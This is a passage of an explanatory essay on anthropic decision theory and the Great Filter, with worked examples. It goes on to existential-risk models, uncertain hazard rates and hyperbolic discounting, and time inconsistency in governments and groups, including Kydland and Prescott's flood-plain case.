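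In the two-room version, there is no earlier self who could want anything, so Armstrong adds a principle he calls irrelevant outside details: if two problems have the same choices, consequences and probabilities, it doesn't matter how they arose. To support it, he imagines that Beauty has forgotten her life before Monday and that someone offers to sell her the memories back. She shouldn't need them to decide about the coupon, so she should decide as she would if there had been no earlier self.

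This principle would fill the gap in Dai's argument for pressing the button. We could imagine someone who existed before the coin flip and wanted you to press, then conclude that her absence makes no difference. But DiGiovanni would deny that the problems are the same, because you have a choice to make only if no earlier self bound you. Armstrong's principle is more convincing for the coupon, where the choice doesn't affect whether anyone exists.

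To cover people who aren't identical, Armstrong introduces linkings, which are restrictions on how two people's decisions can combine. A linking is self-confirming if believing it makes it true. If two copies of Beauty both believe they will choose alike, they will. If they both believe they will choose differently, they will still reason identically and choose alike, so the belief is false. An agent who follows Armstrong's anthropic decision theory adopts self-confirming linkings with anyone willing to do the same, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities. He describes the theory as a version of updateless decision theory for anthropic problems and doesn't claim it is the ideal way to decide.

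At the button, the ordinary probabilities are one half each, so under the theory, someone who values human history should press. It is less clear what a selfish person should do. Armstrong distinguishes a person who cares only about her own physical body from one who also cares about a psychologically identical person living in her place. When only one of two possible copies exists after heads, he gives the physically selfish person a utility of 0 if she is the copy who doesn't exist. This causes no problem in the coupon case, because her choice doesn't affect whether she exists. At the button it does, so we again have to ask where to set the zero of her utility scale.

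Armstrong's approach works better on Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher problem, in which physicists do not know whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher who uses SIA is nearly certain that the larger universe is the real one, and will bet on it at odds of a trillion trillion to one, whatever the experiments show. Suppose the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger one contains a trillion trillion. Under Armstrong's approach, a selfish philosopher bets at even odds, because he gains nothing from the other philosophers' winnings. A philosopher who cares about everyone's total winnings accepts the extreme odds, because in the larger universe a trillion trillion people win the same bet.

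The Doomsday argument uses SSA to predict that humanity will die out sooner than other evidence suggests. If you are a random pick from all the humans who will ever live, you are unlikely to be among the earliest few, so you should expect fewer people to come after you. For the same reason, broad SSA made heads more probable for someone pressing Dai's button. Armstrong replaces the prediction with a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if an event that ensures humanity's survival occurs, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated event of equal probability occurs.

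Suppose that survival and the unrelated event each have a probability of one half, and that a trillion people will live in total if humanity survives but only 100 billion if it doesn't. Someone who wants to raise average wellbeing then values the unrelated coupon 5.5 times as highly as the survival coupon, because £1 adds more to the average when there are fewer people. She chooses as though she expected doom, even though she thinks the two events are equally likely.

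## Whether a later catastrophe is worse news

Dai devised his two cases to dispute the claim that we should hope the Great Filter is behind us and treat any sign that it lies ahead as bad news. Bostrom had applied this claim to Mars. He expected most people to be thrilled if a probe found a vertebrate fossil there, but he would consider it "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover".

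### Why a dead Mars would be good news

Bostrom thinks a past step is a good candidate for the filter if it happened only once on Earth and took a very long time. Flight and sight evolved several times, so he excludes them. The first self-copying molecule and the complex cell, which took about 1.8 billion years to evolve from simpler cells, remain candidates. If life also began independently on Mars, the first of these steps can't be very hard. A more advanced fossil there would rule out more past steps and make it more likely that the filter is still to come.

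A commenter on *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* gave an exact definition of bad news. If X is what you already know and N is what you learn, then

news value of N = expected utility given X and N − expected utility given X.

Bad news has a negative news value. The following Mars example uses invented numbers. Suppose that a single step makes up the whole filter, and that you assign a probability of 0.4 to that step being the origin of life, 0.4 to it being complex cells, and 0.2 to it being some step ahead of us. A future among the stars is worth 1000, and we have an even chance of it if the filter is behind us and almost none if it is ahead. If life starts easily, a search of Mars has a one in ten chance of finding some.

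| What we know about Mars | Chance that the filter is ahead | Expected value of the future | News value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing yet** | 0.20 | 400 | |
| **It has no life** | 0.19 | 404 | +4 |
| **Microbes arose there independently** | 0.33 | 333 | −67 |
| **Vertebrates evolved there** | 1 | 0 | −400 |

A lifeless Mars is only slightly good news because we mostly expected it. It wouldn't prove that we're safe either, since Bostrom allows that there may be one very hard step behind us and another ahead. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) restates the general rule that extraterrestrial life is worse news the closer it is to our own stage of development. Hanson therefore thinks a radio signal from another civilisation would be bad news, and that a nearer source would make it worse.

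Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested the argument by splitting the path into three unknown chances:

- r, the chance that a suitable planet develops simple life;
- s, the chance that simple life goes on to reach our level;
- q, the chance that a civilisation like ours goes on to become visible across the universe.

We see no signs of other civilizations, which implies that r × s × q is tiny. If the three chances are independent, finding simple life on one planet raises our estimate of r and so lowers our estimates of s and q. But Verendel and Häggström also tried assuming that the three chances are always equal, as they might be if each universe generally either favors or hinders complexity. Finding life then raised their estimate of q. They consider this assumption too extreme, but show that a slightly weaker version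 gives the same result. Bostrom's argument therefore works only if the three chances are reasonably independent, and nobody knows whether they are.

### What the rover has found

In July 2024, NASA's Perseverance rover drilled a sample from a spotted rock in an ancient Martian river valley. NASA announced the following year that the sample contains a potential biosignature, meaning something that might have a biological origin but needs more study. According to JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025), the spots contain two iron-rich minerals, vivianite and greigite, that microbes could have left behind as they drew energy from the mud. Heat, acid or certain organic compounds can produce the same minerals without life. The rocks show no sign of heat or acid, but it is unknown whether the organic compounds present could have produced the minerals at low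 temperatures. The rover's project scientist, Katie Stack Morgan, considers explanations without life less likely but still possible.

The rover's instruments have since confirmed that rocks in the same formation contain organic carbon in large, tangled networks of atoms. Thompson (2026), in *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules*, called this another potential clue. It is not proof of life, because such carbon also occurs in meteorites and can form without living things (SciTechDaily, *Perseverance Finds Organic Carbon Preserved Just Beneath the Martian Surface*).

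A firmer answer requires laboratories on Earth, and the sample may never reach one. Exame's *Nasa encontra possível pista de vida em Marte* (2026) reports that the estimated cost of bringing the rover's samples home rose to as much as $11 billion, that they might not arrive until around 2040, and that NASA's budget proposal for 2026 would end the programme.

Even proof of Martian microbes might not be the bad news Bostrom fears. Hanson points out that if life spread between Earth and Mars, we wouldn't learn much, because it would still have begun only once. If it began twice, the evolution of complex cells could still be the hard step. By Bostrom's reasoning, the find so far is mildly bad news.

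### From what to choose to what to hope

Dai doesn't deny that such a find could make a late filter more probable. He denies that this would be bad news, compared with the filter being early. We can put his argument in three steps:

1. If we could choose where to put the filter, we should put it late.
2. If we should choose one thing over another, it can't be the worse news of the two.
3. A late filter is therefore not worse news than an early one.

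Dai supports the first premise with Omega's coin, but the premise also holds for a filter that stops nearly every planet from colonising space. Imagine two universes, each with a million planets, exactly one of which colonises space. In the first universe, the filter is early, and only that planet reaches our stage. In the second, the filter is late, and a thousand planets reach our stage, but 999 of them then fail. If a history like ours is worth H and a future of space colonisation is worth F, the first universe is worth H + F and the second is worth 1000H + F. Someone choosing between whole universes should choose the second if H is positive.

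But for people at our stage, the past is already settled. In the first universe they are certain to get F, while in the second they have one chance in a thousand. One reader of Dai's post said he would immediately press a button marked "early partial great filter/no late great filter". He knows that he exists, so the first half of the label describes a past he can't change. Only evidence that Omega was predicting him would give him a reason to hesitate.

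### Right choices that are bad news

The second premise seems plausible because we normally choose what we hope for. But a fact's news value depends on what you already know, and in the five-year case the same fact can be good news at one time and bad news later. As before, the five years are worth 5 and the rest of the future 1000. Suppose you think your later self is equally likely to choose either date.

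| When you learn that the throw is late | Value you expected before | Value you expect now | News value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In the first minute, before Omega acts** | 503.75 | 505 | +1.25 |
| **On the day of the choice, after a secret throw or none** | 667 | 500 | −167 |

A late toss can be the right choice and still become bad news to a survivor, who compares it with an early toss that is safely over. A commenter made this point against Dai. The commenter preferred a late toss to an early one, but would rather have had an early toss that had already landed tails than either of those.

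The same commenter gave a medical example. A brain tumour diagnosis is bad news, but seeing a doctor about the headache was a good decision, and the diagnosis makes it look even better. Dai could answer that you chose the visit and not the tumour, so the example doesn't quite contradict his premise. A modified version does. Suppose you have forgotten last week, and someone tells you that you saw a brain specialist. This is bad news, because you probably had a reason to go, yet going was the right choice. The visit wasn't bad news when you made the appointment, since you already knew about the headache.

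We can therefore rely on the second premise only if we judge the choice and the news from the same state of knowledge. Dai judges the choice without taking our survival into account, while Bostrom and Hanson judge the news knowing that we have survived.

Another commenter raised the reverse case, in which you wake up to find that you got drunk, bought a lottery ticket and won. The commenter thought that buying the ticket was a bad decision but that winning was clearly good news. Dai disagreed, because in the vast majority of branches of a quantum universe you lost, and he thought it irrational to stop caring about the copies of you that lost once you know that you won. A reader replied that an ordinary lottery might produce the same numbers in all the reasonable branches after you decided to play. Dai's answer would then no longer apply, because hardly any copies of you would have lost.

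### What good and bad news are for

Hanson granted that late filters are good "from a God-view". But he thought that for those of us who know we have passed all the earlier filters, the news that the biggest ones lie ahead is "surely discouraging, if useful". Dai asked whether this discouragement is rational, and suggested that we should try to fight it if it isn't.

Dai became less confident when a reader asked why an ideal agent would rate possibilities it can't bring about, if not to decide what to do. He replied that he should have tried to answer this before writing the post. He admitted that without an explanation of why we sort news into good and bad, his claim "may just reflect confusion about the purpose of calling something 'bad news'".

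One reader thought that hope evolved because getting agitated about an uncertain event makes us try frantically to influence it, and that there was no selection against our also getting agitated about lotteries. The commenter with the tumour example thought a rational agent needs the concept so that it doesn't confuse improving its expectations with improving the world, a mistake that might lead someone to avoid the doctor. Both answers favor Hanson, since we can try to influence a filter only if it is ahead of us.

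Fallenstein took a position between the two, agreeing with Dai that we should choose the late filter but denying that we should be happy to learn that it is late. The reason is that a feeling matters only in a world where someone feels it, while a choice can also matter in worlds where the chooser never exists. In Fallenstein's version of counterfactual mugging, the person who chooses T has followed the policy that gave humanity its best chance, but she is in the one world that her choice will destroy. Any cheerfulness she felt would exist only in that world and help nobody, so Fallenstein advises her to make the choice and be deeply sad about it.

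This position rejects Dai's second premise but keeps the first. It seems compatible with both means-end reasoning and grief, since neither has to imply that the other is right or wrong.

### Grace's argument for a late filter

Bostrom does not count our existence as evidence, because observers will find that they evolved whether intelligent life is common or rare. Grace (2010) counts it in *SIA doomsday*, using the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favors worlds with more observers. Her example has three equally likely worlds with three planets each. The table gives the number of planets that reach each stage.

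| Where the filter is | First stage | Our stage | Final stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before life** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Before intelligent life** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Before colonising space** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Under SIA, the totals make the worlds' relative probabilities 3:5:7. Given that we are at the middle stage, they become 1:1:3, so the filter is ahead of us with probability 3/5. With a realistic number of planets, the 3 in *SIA doomsday*'s second ratio would be enormous, and a late filter would be almost certain.

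Grace's undergraduate thesis compared SIA with two other principles. According to its abstract, quoted in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), two of the three reliably imply that we have underestimated the risk of extinction, while the result under the self-sampling assumption depends on the details.

Anders Sandberg and others emphasise how little we know about the early steps. An empty sky should make us lower all our estimates, but most of all the ones we are least sure of. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, the uncertainty about the emergence of life and intelligence covers at least 100 orders of magnitude, compared with 7 for how long civilisations last, so the silence is mainly evidence that the early steps are hard. This doesn't answer Grace, however, because under SIA our existence is overwhelming evidence against a very large early filter, as *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts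 the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* acknowledges. That paper's reply relies on the possibility that we live in a computer simulation. SIA favours this possibility too if simulations contain enough people like us, and a civilisation would probably have to survive for a long time to run that many simulations.

### Spending to prevent a late filter

Grace's argument made Hanson far more eager to build refuges in which some people could survive a disaster. In *Beware future filters*, he notes that the whole filter must be strong enough to stop more than 10²⁰ stars from producing a visible civilisation. If even a tenth of the filter, measured in powers of ten, lies ahead of us, our chance of getting through is below 1 in 100. He still thinks almost all of it is probably behind us, but he isn't willing to risk our future on that.

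Dai rejects reasoning from SIA, yet he thinks Hanson's spending can be justified. An updateless chooser decides for every copy of herself at once. Money spent on preventing a late filter may help the copies who face one and is wasted by the rest, but more copies live where filters are late.

Suppose the late-filter universe, with a thousand civilisations at our stage, has a probability of 1%, and the early-filter universe, with one, has a probability of 99%. A project costs each civilisation c and brings an expected benefit of b if the filter is ahead. If we count each universe once, the project is worthwhile only if b exceeds 100c. If we count every civilisation, the benefit is 0.01 × 1000 × b = 10b and the cost is (0.01 × 1000 + 0.99) × c = 10.99c, so b need only exceed about 1.1c. Dai gets this result while keeping the probability of a late filter at 1%.

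Some readers thought that anyone who wants to prevent a late filter concedes that it is bad news. Dai replied that he had meant only that it wasn't bad news compared with an early filter. Others questioned the argument for spending.

A copy of us in an early-filter universe can eventually influence a larger share of its universe's resources than a copy in a late-filter universe can. If all thousand civilisations in the late-filter universe survived, they would have to divide the space that the single civilisation in the early-filter universe has to itself. Each would have about a thousandth as much to gain from expansion, which cancels the advantage of numbers unless we also value each civilisation's survival for its own sake.

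The same reader doubted that shelters would work, because if they did, some earlier civilisation would have built them and gone on to colonise the universe. If a project raised the chances of all thousand civilisations by just one percentage point, about ten more would survive. The fewer signs of other civilisations we see, the less we can expect from any precaution that others at our stage would also have tried. The reader was puzzled that evidence of earlier failures should be a reason to spend more.

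Another objection is that early-filter universes may be logically impossible. It might be a matter of logic that technology makes some fatal accident almost unavoidable and that chemistry makes life easy to start. No copies of us would then live in early-filter universes, and Dai's calculation would have to give weight to impossible worlds, as it would for an AI that doesn't yet know a digit of pi.

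## Planning over long horizons

Dai's earlier self wants the late date because it gives everyone five more years if the coin lands heads. Those five years are small compared with the future at risk in the coin flip. Anyone planning for a long future has to weigh delaying the catastrophe against making it less likely, and has to rely on later people to carry out most of the plan.

### What a delay is worth

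As before, y is the value of the years between the two dates and V is the value of everything after them. If a catastrophe has the same probability p on either date, postponing it gains p × y. For Omega's coin this is ½ × 5 = 2.5, however large V is.

Lowering the probability of the late catastrophe by a small amount d is worth d × V. With V = 1000, cutting the risk by a quarter of a percentage point is worth 2.5, as much as the five-year delay. Cutting it from 50% to 49% is worth 10.

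In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve, which equals the average value per year times the number of years. Delaying Omega's throw adds a strip five years wide to that area if the coin lands heads. Lowering the risk raises our chance of getting all the area beyond that strip.

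A delay is worth much more if people can use it to make the catastrophe less likely. Nobody can do this with Omega's coin, which is fair on both dates. But if five years of work could lower the risk from 50% to 48%, the late date would be worth 5 + 0.52 × 1000 = 525, compared with 502.5 for the early one. The lower risk accounts for 20 of the 22.5 difference.

Ord (2024) argues in *On the value of advancing progress* that whether faster progress is good depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. The value of slowing progress likewise depends on whether it delays the end. If we postpone everything by five years, including the end, we gain five years like the present. If the end has a fixed date, we still gain those years but lose the five that would have come last, which might have been much better.

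### A constant risk in every century

Omega's coin is the only danger in Dai's case, but a real future would contain others. Ord and Thomas Adamczewski devised a model of existential risk, the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential, which Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends. In a simple version, humanity faces the same risk r of extinction in every century, and each century that it survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then

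v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, this is 4 centuries' worth of value. If r is 1%, it is 99.

Now suppose we can reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, leaving later risks as they are. This adds f × r to our chance of surviving the century. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and the expected value of those that follow. The gain is therefore

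f × r × v/r = f × v.

If r is high, removing a tenth of this century's risk is more likely to save us, but the future we save is likely to be short. These two effects cancel out, so the value of removing a tenth of the risk doesn't depend on r. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one century.

Thorstad concludes that, across a range of assumptions, high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. High estimates also make delaying a catastrophe more attractive relative to reducing the risk. Suppose Omega's coin adds to the constant risk, each year is worth 1, and we ignore the constant risk during the five years of delay. The delay is still worth 2.5, but V now depends on later risks.

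| Risk in each later century | Expected later future, in years | Cut in Omega's risk that is worth as much as the delay |
|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 400 | 0.625 percentage points |
| **9.1%** | 1,000 | 0.25 percentage points |
| **1%** | 9,900 | 0.025 percentage points |
| **0.1%** | 99,900 | 0.0025 percentage points |

The value of 1000 that we have been using for V corresponds to a later risk of about 9% per century.

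Prevention is far more valuable if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century (a "time of perils") and 0.1% in every later century. If each century is worth v, surviving this one is worth 1000v, so reducing this century's risk by a fraction f gains f × 0.2 × 1000v = 200 × f × v, which is 200 times the gain under a constant risk. The case for prevention therefore depends more on whether the danger will pass than on how high the risk is now.

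Even a low constant risk is a strong assumption over long periods. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a model in which the risk after the time of perils settles at 1 in 10,000 per year. At that rate, humanity has only about a 10⁻⁴³ chance of surviving another million years, which Ord gives as a typical lifespan for a species. Someone who uses such a model is treating it as almost certain that humanity will never achieve a stable, safe civilisation.

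### A risk of unknown size

A planner who doesn't know the risk of catastrophe should work out the expected length of the future under each possible risk, then average those lengths, weighted by probability. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 20% in every century and a 10% chance that it is 0.1%. The expected future is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 999 = 103.5 centuries. If she averaged the two risks first, she would get about 18% per century and expect only 4.6 centuries. Nearly all the value comes from the less likely possibility, because a long future is likely only if the risk is low.

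This kind of averaging can make a planner look like a hyperbolic discounter, as Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a promised reward will disappear, given that it hasn't yet. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of a lender, who should charge interest to match the risk of default. If the hazard rate is known to be λ, the chance that the reward lasts for a time t is e^(−λt), which gives exponential discounting. If the rate is unknown, we average this chance over the possible rates. When their probability density is (1/k) × e^(−λ/k), which has a mean of k, the average is

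1/(1 + kt).

With k = 1 per week, this is the discount formula from the earlier example of $100 in week 10 or $150 in week 11. In week 0, the impatient woman preferred the $150, but when week 10 came, she took the $100. Now suppose she is perfectly patient and discounts the money only because the person offering it might vanish. If the offer still stands after several weeks, she learns that the hazard rate is probably low.

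| Seen from | $100 in week 10 | $150 in week 11 |
|---|---|---|
| **Week 0** | 9.1 | 12.5 |
| **Week 9, if the offer still stands** | 90.9 | 125 |
| **Week 10, if the offer still stands** | 100 | 137.5 |

She prefers the $150 throughout, and it is always worth 1.375 times as much to her as the $100. Yet in week 0 she would take $100 immediately over $150 in a week, because the later reward would be worth only $75 to her. By week 10, the same one-week wait seems much safer.

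In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin distinguish two meanings of hyperbolic discounting. Someone may be more patient about a distant pair of rewards than about a near pair, or she may change her mind about a single pair as it approaches. Sozou's model explains only the first. Suppose a woman decides in February to spend seven hours on her tax return on 1 April rather than eight hours on 15 April. People often want to postpone such a task when the earlier date arrives. In Sozou's model, seeing that the task hasn't gone away gives her no reason to postpone it, and Dasgupta and Maskin think it should make her more resolved to do it on 1 April.

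Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves that someone who may die, or lose her remaining wealth, at an unknown time will keep to her original plan if and only if she discounts exponentially for time itself, provided she updates her probabilities correctly. This holds however the hazard rate changes over time. It also covers a discount rate of zero for time itself, which Ord supports. He rejects discounting value merely because it comes later, but allows that uncertainty about humanity's survival has an effect similar to discounting.

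The survivor of the five-year case also updates on having survived, but she ends up in conflict with her earlier self because Omega makes q, the chance of reaching the choice, depend on what her later self will choose. In the two-reward example, the offer has a 1/11 chance of lasting until week 10 whichever reward the woman would then choose, so her earlier and later selves rank the rewards the same way.

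Time inconsistency can arise when the chance of surviving until 2050 depends on what people would choose once they got there. It need not arise when a choice affects only later hazards. If people choose in 2050 to build safer laboratories, they change the risks after 2050, and their predecessors can agree with the choice.

### When the public predicts the government

A government resembles a person with many later selves, because each administration inherits its predecessors' plans and can usually abandon them. The public makes decisions based on what it expects later administrations to do, so it can play Omega's part without any unusual powers.

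Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there. But once the houses are there, the government's best choice is to build dams to protect them. People foresee this, so they build the houses.

To illustrate the conflict, suppose that living on the plain is worth 3 to the households, that dams cost taxpayers 5, and that a flood is certain to come and would do 10 in damage to unprotected houses.

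| | The government would build dams | The government would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **What households expect from moving in** | +3 | −7 |
| **What they do** | Move in | Stay away |
| **Result for society** | 3 − 5 = −2 | 0 |
| **Result for society if the houses are already there** | −2 | −7 |

A government that could choose its policy before anyone built houses would refuse to build dams, since 0 is better than −2, but once the houses existed it would build the dams, since −2 is better than −7. This conflict has the same form as in Dai's cases, because the government's policy determines whether it ever faces the choice. People will build the houses if and only if the government would protect them.

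Here the earlier government can causally influence the prediction by passing a law before anyone builds, so a follower of CDT has as much reason to bind later governments as a follower of EDT. The later government isn't shortsighted either. Kydland and Prescott emphasise that it may take the entire future into account. But the households have already decided, so its choice can no longer influence them.

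The households don't have to predict perfectly. Suppose they predict the government's policy correctly with probability p, whichever policy it has, and move in whenever they expect dams. A policy of building dams is then worth −2p and a policy of refusing is worth −7 × (1 − p), so refusing is better if p is above 7/9, or about 78%. Below that, too many people move in by mistake and lose their homes. A law against building on the plain avoids this problem because it keeps houses away however badly people predict later policy.

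Kydland and Prescott found the same conflict in monetary policy. In their model, a central bank can reduce unemployment only by producing more inflation than people expect. If it tries to do this every year, people learn to expect the inflation, and the country gets higher prices without lower unemployment. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* credits the idea of dynamic inconsistency with making a stronger case for rules. Before 1977, a government free to act as it liked seemed able to do at least as well as one bound by a rule, because it could always choose to do what the rule required. But being free to refuse to build the dams doesn't help a government if everyone knows it would build them.

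This work contributed to the two economists' 2004 Nobel Prize. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households.

### Groups whose members discount differently

Differences in taste create a separate problem, even without a predictor. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a household of two people, Constantine and Patience, who choose whatever maximizes their total utility. Each day of waiting multiplies a reward's value by 0.5 for Constantine and by 0.8 for Patience. Neither would ever change their mind if choosing alone. Together they must choose between 10 units of utility each on one day and 15 each on the next.

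| When the earlier reward comes | Total value of the earlier reward | Total value of the later reward | Joint choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Today** | 10 + 10 = 20 | 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 | Earlier |
| **Tomorrow** | 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 | 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35 | Later |

If Constantine and Patience can have 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after, they plan today to wait for the 15, but tomorrow they will take the 10. Today, Patience's preferences dominate the total because Constantine gives distant days so little value. Tomorrow, the 10 is available immediately, so his impatience has its full effect.

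Jackson and Yariv prove that if members of a group discount the future differently, any method of combining their preferences into one ranking, not only adding their utilities, will be time inconsistent unless it ignores unanimous preferences or always follows a single member. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), adds that non-dictatorial voting leads to intransitive decisions, in which a group may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

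The household's total is an average of exponential discount functions, and so is the value of a reward with an unknown hazard rate. The woman waiting for $150 nevertheless keeps to her plan, because each week that the offer stands makes high hazard rates less probable, and she gives them less weight in her next calculation. The household doesn't keep to its plan, because waiting doesn't reduce the weight of Constantine's opinion in the total.

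A group can imitate the woman by changing its members' weights. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, show that the group will be consistent if it multiplies each member's weight by their discount factor each day. Tomorrow, Constantine's weight will be 0.5 and Patience's will be 0.8. The earlier reward will then be worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the later one 15 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 13.35, so they will wait as planned. Jackson and Yariv's theorem excludes this solution because it assumes that the group ranks future rewards by the same standard every day.

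Millner and Heal defend changing weights with the example of twins, Ada and Bertha, who share an inheritance equally at 60. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved hers. A planner who again gave both sisters equal weight would take some of Bertha's money and give it to Ada. Most of us would find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed spending her share.

The defence is weaker when the members change. Millner and Heal also imagine a country with enough oil to last for generations, whose citizens decide in each period how much to extract. An impatient citizen of the next generation hasn't enjoyed any of the oil that an impatient citizen burned in this one, so it is hard to justify giving her opinion less weight. If each generation weighs its members' views afresh, later generations will tend to depart from the original plan.

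Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to choose for groups with mixed discount rates. Three quarters were biased towards the present and fewer than 2% were time consistent. Millner and Heal object that participants never had the chance to revise a plan, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have abandoned one.

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which keeping to a plan requires remembering when it began. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can pay $1 million each to expand it and then earn $6 million each per year, starting the next year. Each year of delay multiplies the value of money by 2/3 for Alice and 1/3 for Bob, so Alice wants to expand at once and Bob never wants to.

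| Plan | Alice | Bob | Total, in $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expand now** | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| **Expand after one year** | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| **Expand after two years** | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| **Expand after three years** | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| **Never expand** | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The owners' best joint plan is to wait exactly two years before expanding. But if they repeat the calculation two years later with equal weights, they will again find it best to wait two years. Owners who recalculated every year would never expand, and would end up with 13.50 instead of 14.11. To follow the best plan, they have to count the years and treat the second anniversary differently from the first day.

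The same problem affects companies with many owners. According to *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026), a firm that sets dividends for shareholders with different discount rates becomes time inconsistent even if it just averages their valuations. Governments also face alternation of parties in power, which *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) lists among the causes of inconsistent policy. As a compromise, *Time consistent institutional design* proposes looking for plans that may never be the best but remain undominated in every period, which would let an institution keep to them.

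### Binding and learning

A reversal may be a sensible response to new evidence, and a binding commitment can then do harm. Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries contain more calories but will probably ripen later, though either crop may ripen early. The bird may start by watching the blackberries, then switch to the raspberries when it finds that the blackberries haven't ripened early. It does better by switching than it would if it had to stay at the first bush.

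A commitment can allow for learning if it specifies a rule rather than a single act. Suppose there is an old town near the flood plain. In the first period, households decide whether to build on the plain. The river has a 10% chance of shifting towards the town, and the government learns in the second period whether it has. If it has, the town will suffer damage of 100 unless the government builds dams. The dams still cost 5 and would also protect any new houses.

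| Government's policy | New houses | River stays (90%) | River shifts (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decide when the time comes** | Yes | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Never build dams** | No | 0 | −100 | −10 |
| **Build dams only if the river shifts** | No | 0 | −5 | −0.5 |

The strict promise never to build dams keeps people off the plain, but it is worse than no commitment because it sacrifices the town. The rule does best, and under it households would have only a 10% chance of protection. Moving in would therefore be worth 3 − 0.9 × 10 = −6 to them, so they stay away.

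The rule works because it depends on the river, which the households can't move. A rule to build dams "whenever homes are in danger" would also respond to evidence, but people could produce that evidence by building homes. They would do so, and the result would be −2 again. A good rule therefore responds to facts about the world, but not to the situation the commitment was meant to prevent.

The rule also has to work when officials might misapply it. Suppose that once houses were on the plain, officials would announce a shift in the river with probability e even if none had occurred. Households would then expect protection with probability 0.1 + 0.9e. They would move in only if this exceeded 70%, so the rule would still deter them unless e were above 2/3. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one.

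They also suggest that Congress could legislate economic rules that take effect only after two years, with exceptions for emergencies. This would let later legislators learn from experience while preventing them from exploiting decisions that people have just made. The delay would be of little use on the flood plain, because a house lasts much longer than two years and people could build in the hope that the law would change before the next flood. A flood is also the kind of emergency that would justify an exception.

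The longer a rule stays in force, the more likely it is to face an important situation that nobody planned for. Our rule doesn't cover what to do if engineers invent a dam that costs almost nothing, or if the town moves away. Letting later governments amend the rule would help them deal with such surprises, but the easier it is to amend, the more people will expect someone to amend it in their favor. A longer commitment makes it harder to avoid both problems.

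### How accurate the predictor would have to be

If the future is long, Dai's button requires far more accurate prediction than the flood plain does. As we saw, pressing is the better policy only if Omega's accuracy is above (H + F)/(2H + F), where H is the value of human history so far and F is the value of the future. If every year has the same value, we can measure H and F in years. Ord puts our species' age at about 300,000 years and gives several possible lengths for its future. The table uses these lengths, except in the first row, which uses the constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per year.

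| How much longer humanity can expect to last | Accuracy needed for pressing | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **10,000 years, at the constant yearly risk** | 50.8% | Just under 1 in 2 |
| **700,000 years, to a typical species' lifespan** | 76.9% | About 1 in 4 |
| **1 billion years, while the Earth is habitable** | 99.97% | About 1 in 3,300 |
| **1 trillion years, around other stars** | 99.99997% | About 1 in 3.3 million |

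People who expect a short future could rely on a predictor of fairly ordinary accuracy when they press, but those who hope for a long future in space would need an extraordinarily accurate one. If they also expect later years to be better than past ones, they would need even more accuracy than the table shows.

No human forecaster could show that she met the higher standards. To be 95% confident that her error rate was below 1 in 3,300, we would need about 10,000 independent predictions without a mistake. For 1 in 3.3 million, we would need about 10 million. Omega made its prediction a million years in advance, and our species hasn't existed long enough to check even one of its own forecasts over that period.

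Even much shorter forecasts can go wrong in predictable ways. A 1969 study by Albert Hirsch and Michael Lovell found that people's forecasting errors were systematically related to earlier sales. Kydland and Prescott reply that the survey may have measured expectations badly, and that people would correct such errors once they knew about them. But someone forecasting a choice a million years away would never receive the feedback needed to correct their errors.

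The five-year case requires only a predictor who is better than chance, and the flood plain case requires households to predict correctly about 78% of the time. Households can read the law and see what happened after the last flood. A government that wants them to predict its behaviour can help by publishing its rule and keeping to it.
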